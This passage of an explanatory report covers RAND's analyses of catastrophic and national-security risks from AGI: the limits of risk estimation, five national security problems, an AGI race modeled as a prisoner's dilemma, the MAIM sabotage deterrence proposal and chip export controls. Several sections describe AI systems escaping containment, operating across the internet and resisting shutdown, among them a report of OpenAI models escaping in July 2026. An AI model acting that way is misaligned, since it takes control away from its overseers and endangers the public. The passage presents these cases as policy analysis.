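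The chapter also treats recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. This conflicts with its main argument, that AI does most of its harm by making nuclear wars and pandemics more likely. If so, the food stockpiles and faster medical research that the assessment recommends for those hazards would also help after an AI catastrophe.

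### Why AI has no frequency

Estimating how often something happens requires a record of past events or a good model of what causes them. Scientists have both for asteroid impacts, and their rate hardly changes from century to century.

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about the future risk. Suppose the risk has been the same every year since the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, appeared in 1956. By the usual 95 percent standard, 70 years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 4 percent, and a yearly risk of 4 percent would mean roughly a 70 percent chance of catastrophe over the next 30 years. The record is therefore consistent with almost any forecast. The assumption of constant risk is also false, because a theorem-proving program from 1956 provides no evidence about the danger of a frontier model.

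People's reactions to forecasts can also change the risk from AI, whereas predictions don't alter an asteroid's orbit. A frightening forecast might lead governments to regulate AI, and a reassuring one might lead companies to take more chances. The assessment uses the term "deep uncertainty" when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them.

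### The panel of March 2024

RAND's experts had disagreed with one another seven months earlier, at a public event on whether AI is an existential risk. Three of the five panelists, Boudreaux, Geist and Kalra, also co-wrote the assessment. RAND reported in its newsletter what each of them feared most, and The Debrief reported whether they thought AI threatened humanity's future.

| Panelist | Greatest concern | Does AI threaten humanity's future? |
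|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Boudreaux | Gradual loss of institutions and human agency | Yes |
| Jeff Alstott | Terrorists using AI to make weapons, such as a revived smallpox virus | Yes |
| Edward Geist | Machines that repeat human mistakes faster and on a larger scale | Uncertain |
| Nidhi Kalra | Climate change, nuclear war and inequality, which AI could inflame | Not at present |
| Jonathan Welburn | Wealth and decisions concentrated among the owners of technology | Not at present |

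Part of the disagreement was over what "existential" means. Boudreaux said that humanity could be lost without anyone dying, if people no longer engaged in meaningful activity or felt connected to one another. Someone could accept this and still agree with Kalra that the species is resilient. Boudreaux returned to this theme in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), where he asks how people would notice that they were losing their agency by handing decisions to machines.

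Alstott's disagreement with Kalra was more about facts. He said that knowledge had been the main barrier to biological weapons, that an attacker no longer needed much special equipment, and that AI could supply the knowledge. According to Kalra's chapter, information is not enough, because making the weapon is a further barrier. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with LLMs did not do significantly better, supports Kalra's view so far. But the trial tested beginners, and Alstott's fear could be justified even if AI does not help them.

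Geist compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said existing arsenals probably could not kill everyone, but a country could build one that might. On this view, the limits of present AI do not determine what someone might build later.

The assessment's chapter on AI is closest to Kalra's position and uses the same image of gas on a fire that she used at the event. Boudreaux worked on the assessment's general framework, which counts reduced human capability as a form of catastrophe. The finished assessment does not show how much its authors disagreed about AI.

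### What reviews and expert opinion can establish

A literature review can show that AI can fail in certain ways, since researchers have already fooled image-recognition systems and corrupted training data, but it is limited to the evidence that exists. This review also began with articles published by September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, although the team added some later work.

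Surveys can fill the gap with opinions. The assessment cites a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer of 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was also 5 percent in an identical 2016 survey, and 2 percent in a similar one in 2019. AI advanced enormously between 2016 and 2022, so one might expect the answers to have changed if they were based on evidence about AI systems. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but nobody has been able to check a forecast of an AI catastrophe, so there is no way to tell which experts are good at making them.

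Experts may be more useful on narrower questions. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND asked 24 specialists which laws and policies seemed most promising. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. The results can show where informed people agree, but not whether the policies would work.

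Others have tried to supply the modeling that RAND found lacking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six AI risks step by step from hazard to harm. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, go further by proposing to estimate probabilities with methods engineers developed for hazards such as nuclear reactors. Their strongest point is that evaluators already make assumptions about which risks matter most and often fail to write them down. A written estimate at least lets others argue with it. But engineers can test how often a reactor valve fails, and nobody has comparable data for most steps toward an AI catastrophe.

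Governments can make some decisions without a precise probability. Suppose a safety program costs $3 billion over 30 years and a global catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a threshold that the assessment quotes from a paper for the United Nations. The program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by $3 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 0.03 percentage points. Officials then only have to judge whether the program is likely to lower the chance by more than that, which is easier than estimating the whole risk.

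Any such judgment about AI will need frequent revision. The law requires a report only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes, and the next is not due until December 2033.

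## AGI as five national security problems

Willis and colleagues could not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but Mitre and Predd proposed a way for the US government to plan without such an estimate. Their short February 2025 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, sorts AGI's effects on national security into five problems and recommends judging any strategy against all of them. A month later, Mitre (2025) summarized the paper for a Senate subcommittee in testimony with the same title.

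### Planning without a forecast

As in their other work, Mitre and Predd treat AGI as plausible without predicting when it will come or what the world will look like afterward. A notice for a talk on the paper at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls the subject "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty".

They consider it dangerous to base a strategy on a single forecast. A government that was sure AGI would arrive within two years might spend heavily on a crash program and frighten its rivals. If AGI then took twenty years, the government would have started an arms race for nothing. A government that expected AGI in twenty years would have no plan if it arrived in two.

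*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a similar argument from history. Presidents rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 11, 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended President Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. These cases are a good argument for having contingency plans, but they don't show which surprises to plan for.

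RAND has since reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, many of them in the 2030s. Forecasters read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The review also found that forecasting methods were still immature, which supports Mitre and Predd's decision not to rely on a date.

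### Decisive weapons and shifts in power

The first problem, which Mitre and Predd call "wonder weapons", is that AGI might suddenly give one country a weapon so effective that its rivals could not respond. Mitre's example is an AI system that is extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defenses. Its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all the other side's nuclear weapons.

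A wonder weapon could also be defensive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists possible wonder weapons, drawing on RAND's paper and on Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series. The list includes new weapons of mass destruction, huge numbers of drones, and defenses against weapons of mass destruction. A country with a reliable shield against nuclear missiles could attack others without fearing nuclear retaliation.

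In a June 2025 talk, Mitre said that no such weapon yet existed, according to SMA's summary of the event, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In the cyber example, a country that had lost its ability to retaliate by computer might still have missiles, so the strike would not settle a conflict between nuclear powers unless it also disabled the target's nuclear forces. The attacker would have to be confident that it had missed nothing, without being able to test the whole attack in advance.

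The second problem is a broader shift in power, which could happen without any single decisive weapon. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose research on military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but by the Second World War the United States and Japan were using them more effectively. Mitre expects AGI to affect some basic choices in warfare:

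- whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them
- whether a few precise weapons are better than many cheap ones
- whether commanders should make decisions centrally or leave them to units in the field

The mobile missile launchers that Geist and Lohn studied are an example of the first choice. If AI made launchers easy to find, countries that had spent decades learning to hide them would lose much of their investment.

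The first two problems call for different policies. If a wonder weapon is likely, being first by a few months could matter enormously. If adoption matters more, a country could come second in building AGI and still benefit most by training its people and changing its institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* favors the second view, arguing that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, affects strategy by degrees and has uses throughout the economy. Mitre and Predd include both possibilities because they don't think anyone can yet rule out either.

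### Nonexperts and artificial entities

The third problem is that AGI might help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction. Mitre says it could be a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. He acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but he thinks other advances are lowering the practical barriers. For instance, AI agents can carry out some of the steps.

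How serious this is depends on the weapon. Mitre's example is malicious software, which a person can write, test and release from a computer, so an AI agent could do nearly all the work. A biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues and the paper by Brent and McKelvey suggest different answers about how much AI helps with that. The same policy may therefore be urgent for malware but premature for pathogens, or it may be urgent for pathogens because they would do much more damage.

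The fourth problem is that AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor in world affairs, alongside states and companies. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its closed environment and operates across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, people lose control of it, because a system pursuing an objective has a reason to resist being turned off.

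What Mitre described was hypothetical when he testified. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 have since done part of it, though on a task that people had given them.

### Instability before and after AGI

The fifth problem is that the pursuit of AGI could itself lead to conflict. Mitre argues that governments will act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and those beliefs could be wrong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will soon have a decisive weapon. It puts its loss at 100 if the rival gets the weapon and at 20 if it attacks the rival's data centers now. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so attacking looks better. If inspections or good intelligence reduced the estimate to 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 10 and waiting would look better, even if the rival's technology were the same.

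In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays that Mitre and Predd helped edit, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) consider whether the danger is greatest before AGI, while nobody is sure who is close to it. AGI's arrival would remove some of this uncertainty but would not necessarily make the world stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-guided weapons could destroy nuclear forces or their command systems, which would undermine confidence in a second strike. That danger could last as long as the weapons did.

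The same paper treats the number of separate risks as a reason not to race at all. Mitre and Predd's list is compatible with both that conclusion and a well-prepared race, because they offer the problems as a way to compare strategies and do not rank them.

### One million programmers

Mitre began his testimony by asking what the US government would do if, within the next few years, a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of one million computer programmers "at the touch of a button". Each would be as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

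If there are 30 million programmers in the world, the top 1 percent is 300,000 people, so the company would have more than three times as many excellent programmers as there are humans at that level. Mitre's main concern is the balance between attack and defense in computer security. The skill that finds a flaw in a program can be used to repair it or to break in. Defenders have to install each repair on every vulnerable machine, while an attacker may need only one machine they missed. The outcome would depend heavily on who got the programmers first and how long their lead lasted.

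The announcement of AI programmers would raise all five problems at once. The programmers might find enough software flaws for a decisive cyberattack. Countries whose companies and armed forces could use them would gain an advantage over other countries. A criminal could rent ten of them to write malware, and the programmers might escape human control. A rival government might assume that the worst of these outcomes was already under way.

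By late 2026 parts of the hypothetical have come true. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, developers run them in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The figure of one million is also less fanciful than it was. A person who works 40 hours a week is at work for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, whereas an agent can run all the time. At human speed, it would take about 238,000 agents to match the hours of a million people:

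1,000,000 × 40 ÷ 168 ≈ 238,000

At ten times human speed, it would take about 24,000. This estimate counts only hours of work and assumes that each agent is as good as an excellent programmer at the entire job. But agents are still more reliable on work that a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests, than on deciding what to build.

Progress has also been more gradual than Mitre's story suggests. The abilities arrived over a series of models, so defenders had time to use each one before the next appeared. But gradual change never produces the single announcement that would bring officials to an emergency meeting. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, and a sudden jump could happen inside a company before the public or the government heard of it.

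### How progress on one problem can worsen another

Mitre stressed in his June 2025 talk that reducing one of these risks could increase another. If the United States hurried to get a wonder weapon first, for example, its developers would have less time to test whether they could control the system, and rivals would have more reason to attack. Sharing advanced models with allies would help them adopt AI, but each new user could leak the models to terrorists. If the United States slowed down to make AI safer, a less careful country might move ahead.

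RAND's researchers have since expressed some of these conflicts mathematically. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the possibility of wonder weapons as a source of instability between the United States and China. In another model, RAND weighs the expected benefit of being first against loss of control, misuse by nonexperts and war between great powers.

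The five problems can be used to judge a policy. For example, suppose the US government decided who could run the most capable American models and kept those models in guarded data centers. The table scores this policy on each problem from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The scores are invented for illustration and do not come from RAND.

| Problem | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive weapons | +1 | Officials would learn of a new weapon early and could keep it from rivals |
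| Shifts in power | −1 | Companies and allies would adopt AI more slowly |
| Nonexperts | +2 | Terrorists would find it much harder to use the best models |
| Artificial entities | +1 | Fewer copies would run, in places where officials could shut them down |
| Instability | −2 | Rivals might see a secret weapons program and rush to match or sabotage it |

The total is +1, so the policy looks slightly better than doing nothing. But the total falls to −3 if instability counts three times as much as the other problems, and rises to +3 if artificial entities do instead. The scores also depend on facts outside the government's control. Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can download, and if these were nearly as dangerous as the American ones, the score for nonexperts might fall from +2 to 0 and the total to −1.

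Under the framework, someone who supports government control because of terrorism also has to explain what it would do to relations with China. Two people who disagree about a policy can find out whether they disagree about its score on a problem or about the weight that problem should get. Mitre and Predd do not provide the weights, which would decide the answer for many policies.

### Whether AGI is defined well enough

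Mitre's version of RAND's usual definition of AGI refers to "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". It leaves open how many tasks are enough, which humans the system is compared with, and whether the system must be affordable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites the five problems, notes that OpenAI's charter instead refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard in office jobs and still be poor at planning a military campaign.

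Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* similarly warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will be slow to accept that such a system exists, especially if its intelligence is unlike their own.

The vagueness can affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on a RAND game about an AGI crisis, found that players' advice depended on what they understood AGI to be. If a president asked such a group whether to treat a rival's new model as AGI, its members might give different answers because they defined AGI differently.

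Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, has a more basic objection. According to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he thinks it is a strategic mistake to wait for a "messianic" AGI when "spiky" breakthroughs, which are strong in some areas and weak in others, already matter. A system that only wrote software could cause the entire crisis of the million programmers without being AGI, and a chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen would only need to be good at biology.

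Mitre and Predd's definition of AGI is good enough for choosing which dangers to study, but it would be a poor trigger for action. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives," people would disagree about whether it had. Officials could avoid that dispute by choosing a separate warning sign for each problem, and these signs might appear years apart. Examples include a model that can break into well-defended networks without help, or one that can copy itself to outside computers.

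RAND seems to be moving in this direction. Its AGI center now says it wants to get past disagreements over definitions and consider practical consequences. In January 2026, RAND experts joined Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu at a meeting on how to understand advanced AI for policy purposes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that they discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking whatever happens.

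### Loss of control as one problem among five

Mitre and Predd gave loss of control a higher priority than RAND's studies of 2018 and 2020, which had left such dangers outside their scope. In 2025 the head of a RAND division told a Senate armed services subcommittee that defense planners should prepare for loss of control. Listing it beside weapons and rivalry, which those planners already study, probably made it easier for them to take seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly lists three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI.

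Many people who worry about extinction would say that this ranks loss of control too low, because a country benefits from a wonder weapon or a favorable shift in power only if it can control its AI. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a strategy in which democracies race to stay ahead of China in AI, predicts that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". On this view, success on the other problems depends on control, so doing well on them cannot make up for losing it.

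Suppose a faster program would reduce the chance of losing the race to China by 10 percentage points but raise the chance of permanently losing control by 1 point. The program is worthwhile only if losing control would be less than ten times as bad as losing the race. A planner who considered the two outcomes equally bad would approve it, while one who thought that losing control could mean extinction or permanent rule by machines would reject it.

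Mitre and Predd do not say whether the five problems deserve equal weight. But listing them together encourages readers to treat them as equals, and the testimony introduces loss of control only as the extreme form of the fourth problem. CNAS, by contrast, devoted a whole report, *Sovereign Agents*, to how people might lose control irreversibly. The strongest reason to treat loss of control separately is that it could be permanent, whereas a country can recover from a cyberattack or regain lost influence.

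*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that military advisers must frame existential dangers from AI differently from nuclear or chemical weapons. It still argues that the "Free World" should win the race to AGI.

### What the five problems leave out

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) objects to studying AI one threat at a time, because a list may suggest that governments can protect themselves by fixing each threat separately, when AI is changing the conditions in which all threats arise. Mitre and Predd partly avoid this, since their categories are broad and they emphasize that the problems interact. *Preserving security* also observes that it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out how to build a particular one, and "wonder weapons" is such a class. But claims about such a broad category are hard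 to disprove, as are claims about unknown technologies in the debate over extinction.

The most important omission is the abuse of AI by a country's own rulers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among its major challenges, along with a scramble for resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. A government that controlled the best models could use them to watch its citizens or to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. National security analysts can easily miss this danger because they usually treat the government as what needs protecting. Adding domestic abuse of power to the table in the worked example, with a score of −2, changes the total from +1 to −1.

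Private companies also have a smaller role in the framework than they do in practice. The five problems are mostly about what states, terrorists and AI systems might do, though Mitre does mention corporations as competitors in the race. In a video RAND published with his testimony, he also said that one difficulty for the government is that others are developing the technology. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that the leading AI companies increasingly rival states in power because they can build new models and hold most of the knowledge of how those models behave. In the million-programmer story, the company learns what it has before the government does and can choose when to announce it.

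The list also has no separate heading for economic upheaval or ordinary accidents, both of which RAND has since studied. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) drew on 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI, which put the legitimacy of institutions at risk as well as jobs and output. RAND (2026) warned in July that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after losses from those incidents. A steady series of moderate failures would not fit well under any of Mitre and Predd's headings, though it could be the most common kind of harm.

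### RAND's later strategies

Mitre and Predd described problems and left the solutions for later. In 2026 RAND researchers proposed several different strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It would do this by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons. They keep Mitre and Predd's premise that no forecast is reliable, but give more weight to instability than to being first.

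In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that people on different sides could share. They propose an AI ecosystem in which humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security system stable enough for countries to build that ecosystem. Their coauthors include Geist and Boudreaux, who raised the loss of human agency at RAND's 2024 panel.

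A longer RAND paper on superintelligence followed in September 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now to keep as many options open as possible. Its two aims are to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". Preventing loss of control, which the 2025 testimony treated as the extreme case of one of its five problems, is therefore one of the two aims. The paper also covers some topics the earlier list left out, including preparing society for disruption and sharing the benefits of AI.

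The conflicts that Mitre described remain under a strategy of keeping options open. The strategy calls for the United States to understand advanced AI systems abroad and the computing power behind them, and that knowledge could prevent a war based on a false alarm. But a rival that discovered American spies in its data centers might conclude that an attack was coming.

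## Competition with China and the risk of catastrophe

An American company that was six months ahead of its Chinese rivals but needed nine months to test a new model properly would have to cut the testing short or give up its lead. This is one of the conflicts Mitre described among the five national security problems. RAND's researchers have looked for policies that would reduce the risk of catastrophe without giving up the American lead.

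### Where the two countries' interests overlap

In an August 2025 paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND asked whether each of Mitre and Predd's five problems would push Washington and Beijing toward conflict, competition or cooperation. According to RAND's newsletter, they thought AGI could make war between the two countries more likely but could also give both a reason to reduce risks together. They expected "at least some degree of cooperation" to leave both countries better off, but thought it would take deliberate diplomacy.

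The essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published the next month, describes many of these pressures in detail. RAND commissioned it jointly with Perry World House, an international affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania. Karl Mueller is the only one of the six contributors who works at RAND. The table sorts some of the collection's arguments, rather than Chase and Marcellino's, under the five problems.

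| Problem | Pressure toward conflict or competition | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive weapons | A country that fears one may attack first | Reassurance could make an attack seem unnecessary |
| Shifts in power | Each country wants the economic and military gains | Both could profit from sharing technology |
| Nonexperts | AI's commercial value discourages limits on access | Both countries are possible targets of terrorists |
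| Artificial entities | Competition leads developers to cut corners | Neither wants the other to lose control of its AI |
| Instability | Each may misjudge how far the other has got | Visible progress and regular talks reduce mistakes |

American and Chinese interests overlap most on terrorism and loss of control, since an engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system could harm both countries wherever it began. They overlap least on decisive weapons, because one country's gain is the other's loss.

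### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when two countries would race to build artificial general intelligence even though both fear it could cause a catastrophe. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In this puzzle, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

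In the AGI version, each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by taking resources away from safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. If they make the same choice, their chances are equal. When either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. A country with a cautious rival gains by accelerating if:

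(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the advantage of first place over second. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the harm from a catastrophe is small and when it is large.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
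| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would each get 60 if both were cautious. When the cost is 30, a country does best by being cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it should also accelerate, because it then gets 30 instead of 10. Even a severe shared danger is therefore not enough to stop the race. Each country also needs a way to check what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

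A believable promise to share the benefits of AGI could also make the race safer by raising the value of second place. If second place were worth 70 instead of 20 in the formula, accelerating would be worth only 7.5, and caution would be stable even at the lower cost.

A second version of the model has many rounds, and AGI arrives at random in one of them. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose each country sticks to one strategy, with the numbers above and a cost of 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as each country earns at least about 1.1 more per round from caution than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, each must earn at least 10 more per round. An agreement would thus be easier to keep while AGI seemed far away. Countries could also threaten to accelerate permanently after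 a rival's first violation, but only if they could detect it.

The most questionable assumption is that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which means that a country gains no safety by being careful once its rival has sped up. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption could change the result. For example, if a second hurried program doubled the cost from 30 to 60, joining the race would yield 0 and staying cautious would still yield 10, so slowing down alone would be the better choice.

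### Whether speed is dangerous

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer, because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, it could help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Her argument depends on each government being able to follow the other's progress, such as through published test results. She admits that a country might put itself at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival kept secrets.

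Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers speed a danger in itself and argues that AI companies already cut corners to keep up with one another. They had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted only days or weeks. He concedes that better testing methods explain some of the change. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do. He fears a "flash war" between armed forces, in which automated systems respond to one another too fast for people to intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash."

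Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On that schedule, a faster race could remove little uncertainty, and there is very little time for safety work.

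Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The fear eased in 1961, largely because satellite photographs showed how few long-range missiles the Soviets had. Brundage wants common safety standards, ways to verify that countries follow them, and rewards for those that do. These would give governments much of the same information without requiring anyone to hurry.

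### Whether anyone can win

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that the winner of the race could dominate other nuclear powers. He notes that nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion. AGI would change this only if the country that had it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop them from reaching their targets.

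Destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, while the enemy added decoys and moved its launchers. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Geist, the RAND historian who co-wrote the 2018 study of AI and nuclear war. Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer.

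Fearon therefore concludes that decisive weapons and shifts in power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI projects. He worries more about terrorists with AI-designed weapons and about propaganda that leaves people unable to trust one another. His argument about conquest is persuasive, but a country could be safe from invasion and still lose much of its wealth and influence. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish early AGI leads that would fade from those that would reinforce themselves until one country dominated economically. Fearon also takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, which a threat to bomb cities might not deter.

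Leaders may not believe such reassurance, and Mueller, like Mitre, thinks what they believe matters more than whether it is true. If China's leaders thought an American AGI would leave them helpless, they might attack data centers, sabotage software or assassinate researchers. Or they might let the Americans build AGI first, then copy the technology and apply it better.

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. These can conflict. For example, leaving data centers exposed might reassure China that it could still stop a hostile American AGI, but it would also make an attack easier. Mueller favors steps with few such side effects, including backup capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack. He also advises the US government not to exaggerate AGI's military power, though he recognizes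 that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, explain why a treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspecting an AI system would require seeing code and data that reveal military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by giving it digital watermarks or separate hardware. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the superpowers moved their nuclear missiles into underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground so that observers could tell the two apart.

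However, a government could cheat by leaving out the watermark, which is easier than disguising a silo. The scheme would also do little about loss of control, because a civilian system could escape as easily as a military one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a harsher way to restrain the race in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, and they argue that no government would try if all of them knew this. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to physically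 damaging a data center.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the proposal in March 2025. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that spies could not reliably tell when a rival was about to reach superintelligence, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. In his view, the threat also gives a country little reason to stop, since it would lose its program whether it stopped or was sabotaged.

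The RAND critics' greatest worry was that MAIM could start a war by mistake. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, while MAIM depends on attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centers are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Even a country that refused to stop would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. Minor sabotage would come first, as a warning, and governments could later replace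 much of the spying with agreed inspections.

They also propose acting when AI does AI research with no human involvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion." They deny that a threat has to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

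The reply deals better with the number of targets than with the problem of warning. A country could delay one project by spoiling a single training run, without destroying a whole industry. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and they may hand over the rest of the research gradually. Human involvement may not end on any clear date, and foreign spies would find it harder than the company's own staff to judge how much remained. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. If so, rivals would have time to notice, but those projections are guesses about something that has never happened.

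MAIM also discourages countries from protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. Some of that protection would keep terrorists and thieves from getting dangerous models, so MAIM could increase the risk of misuse even if it reduced the risk of war.

Mazarr suggests an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. His plan is less provocative than MAIM and would also help against terrorists and accidents. But he accepts that a single dramatic threshold could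 again tempt the countries to attack, and that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters think the controls serve both competition and safety. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate their production. A rival that cannot buy enough chips falls further behind, and the leader can spend some of the extra time on safety. If controls lengthened the American company's lead from six months to twelve, it could finish its nine months of testing and still be three months ahead.

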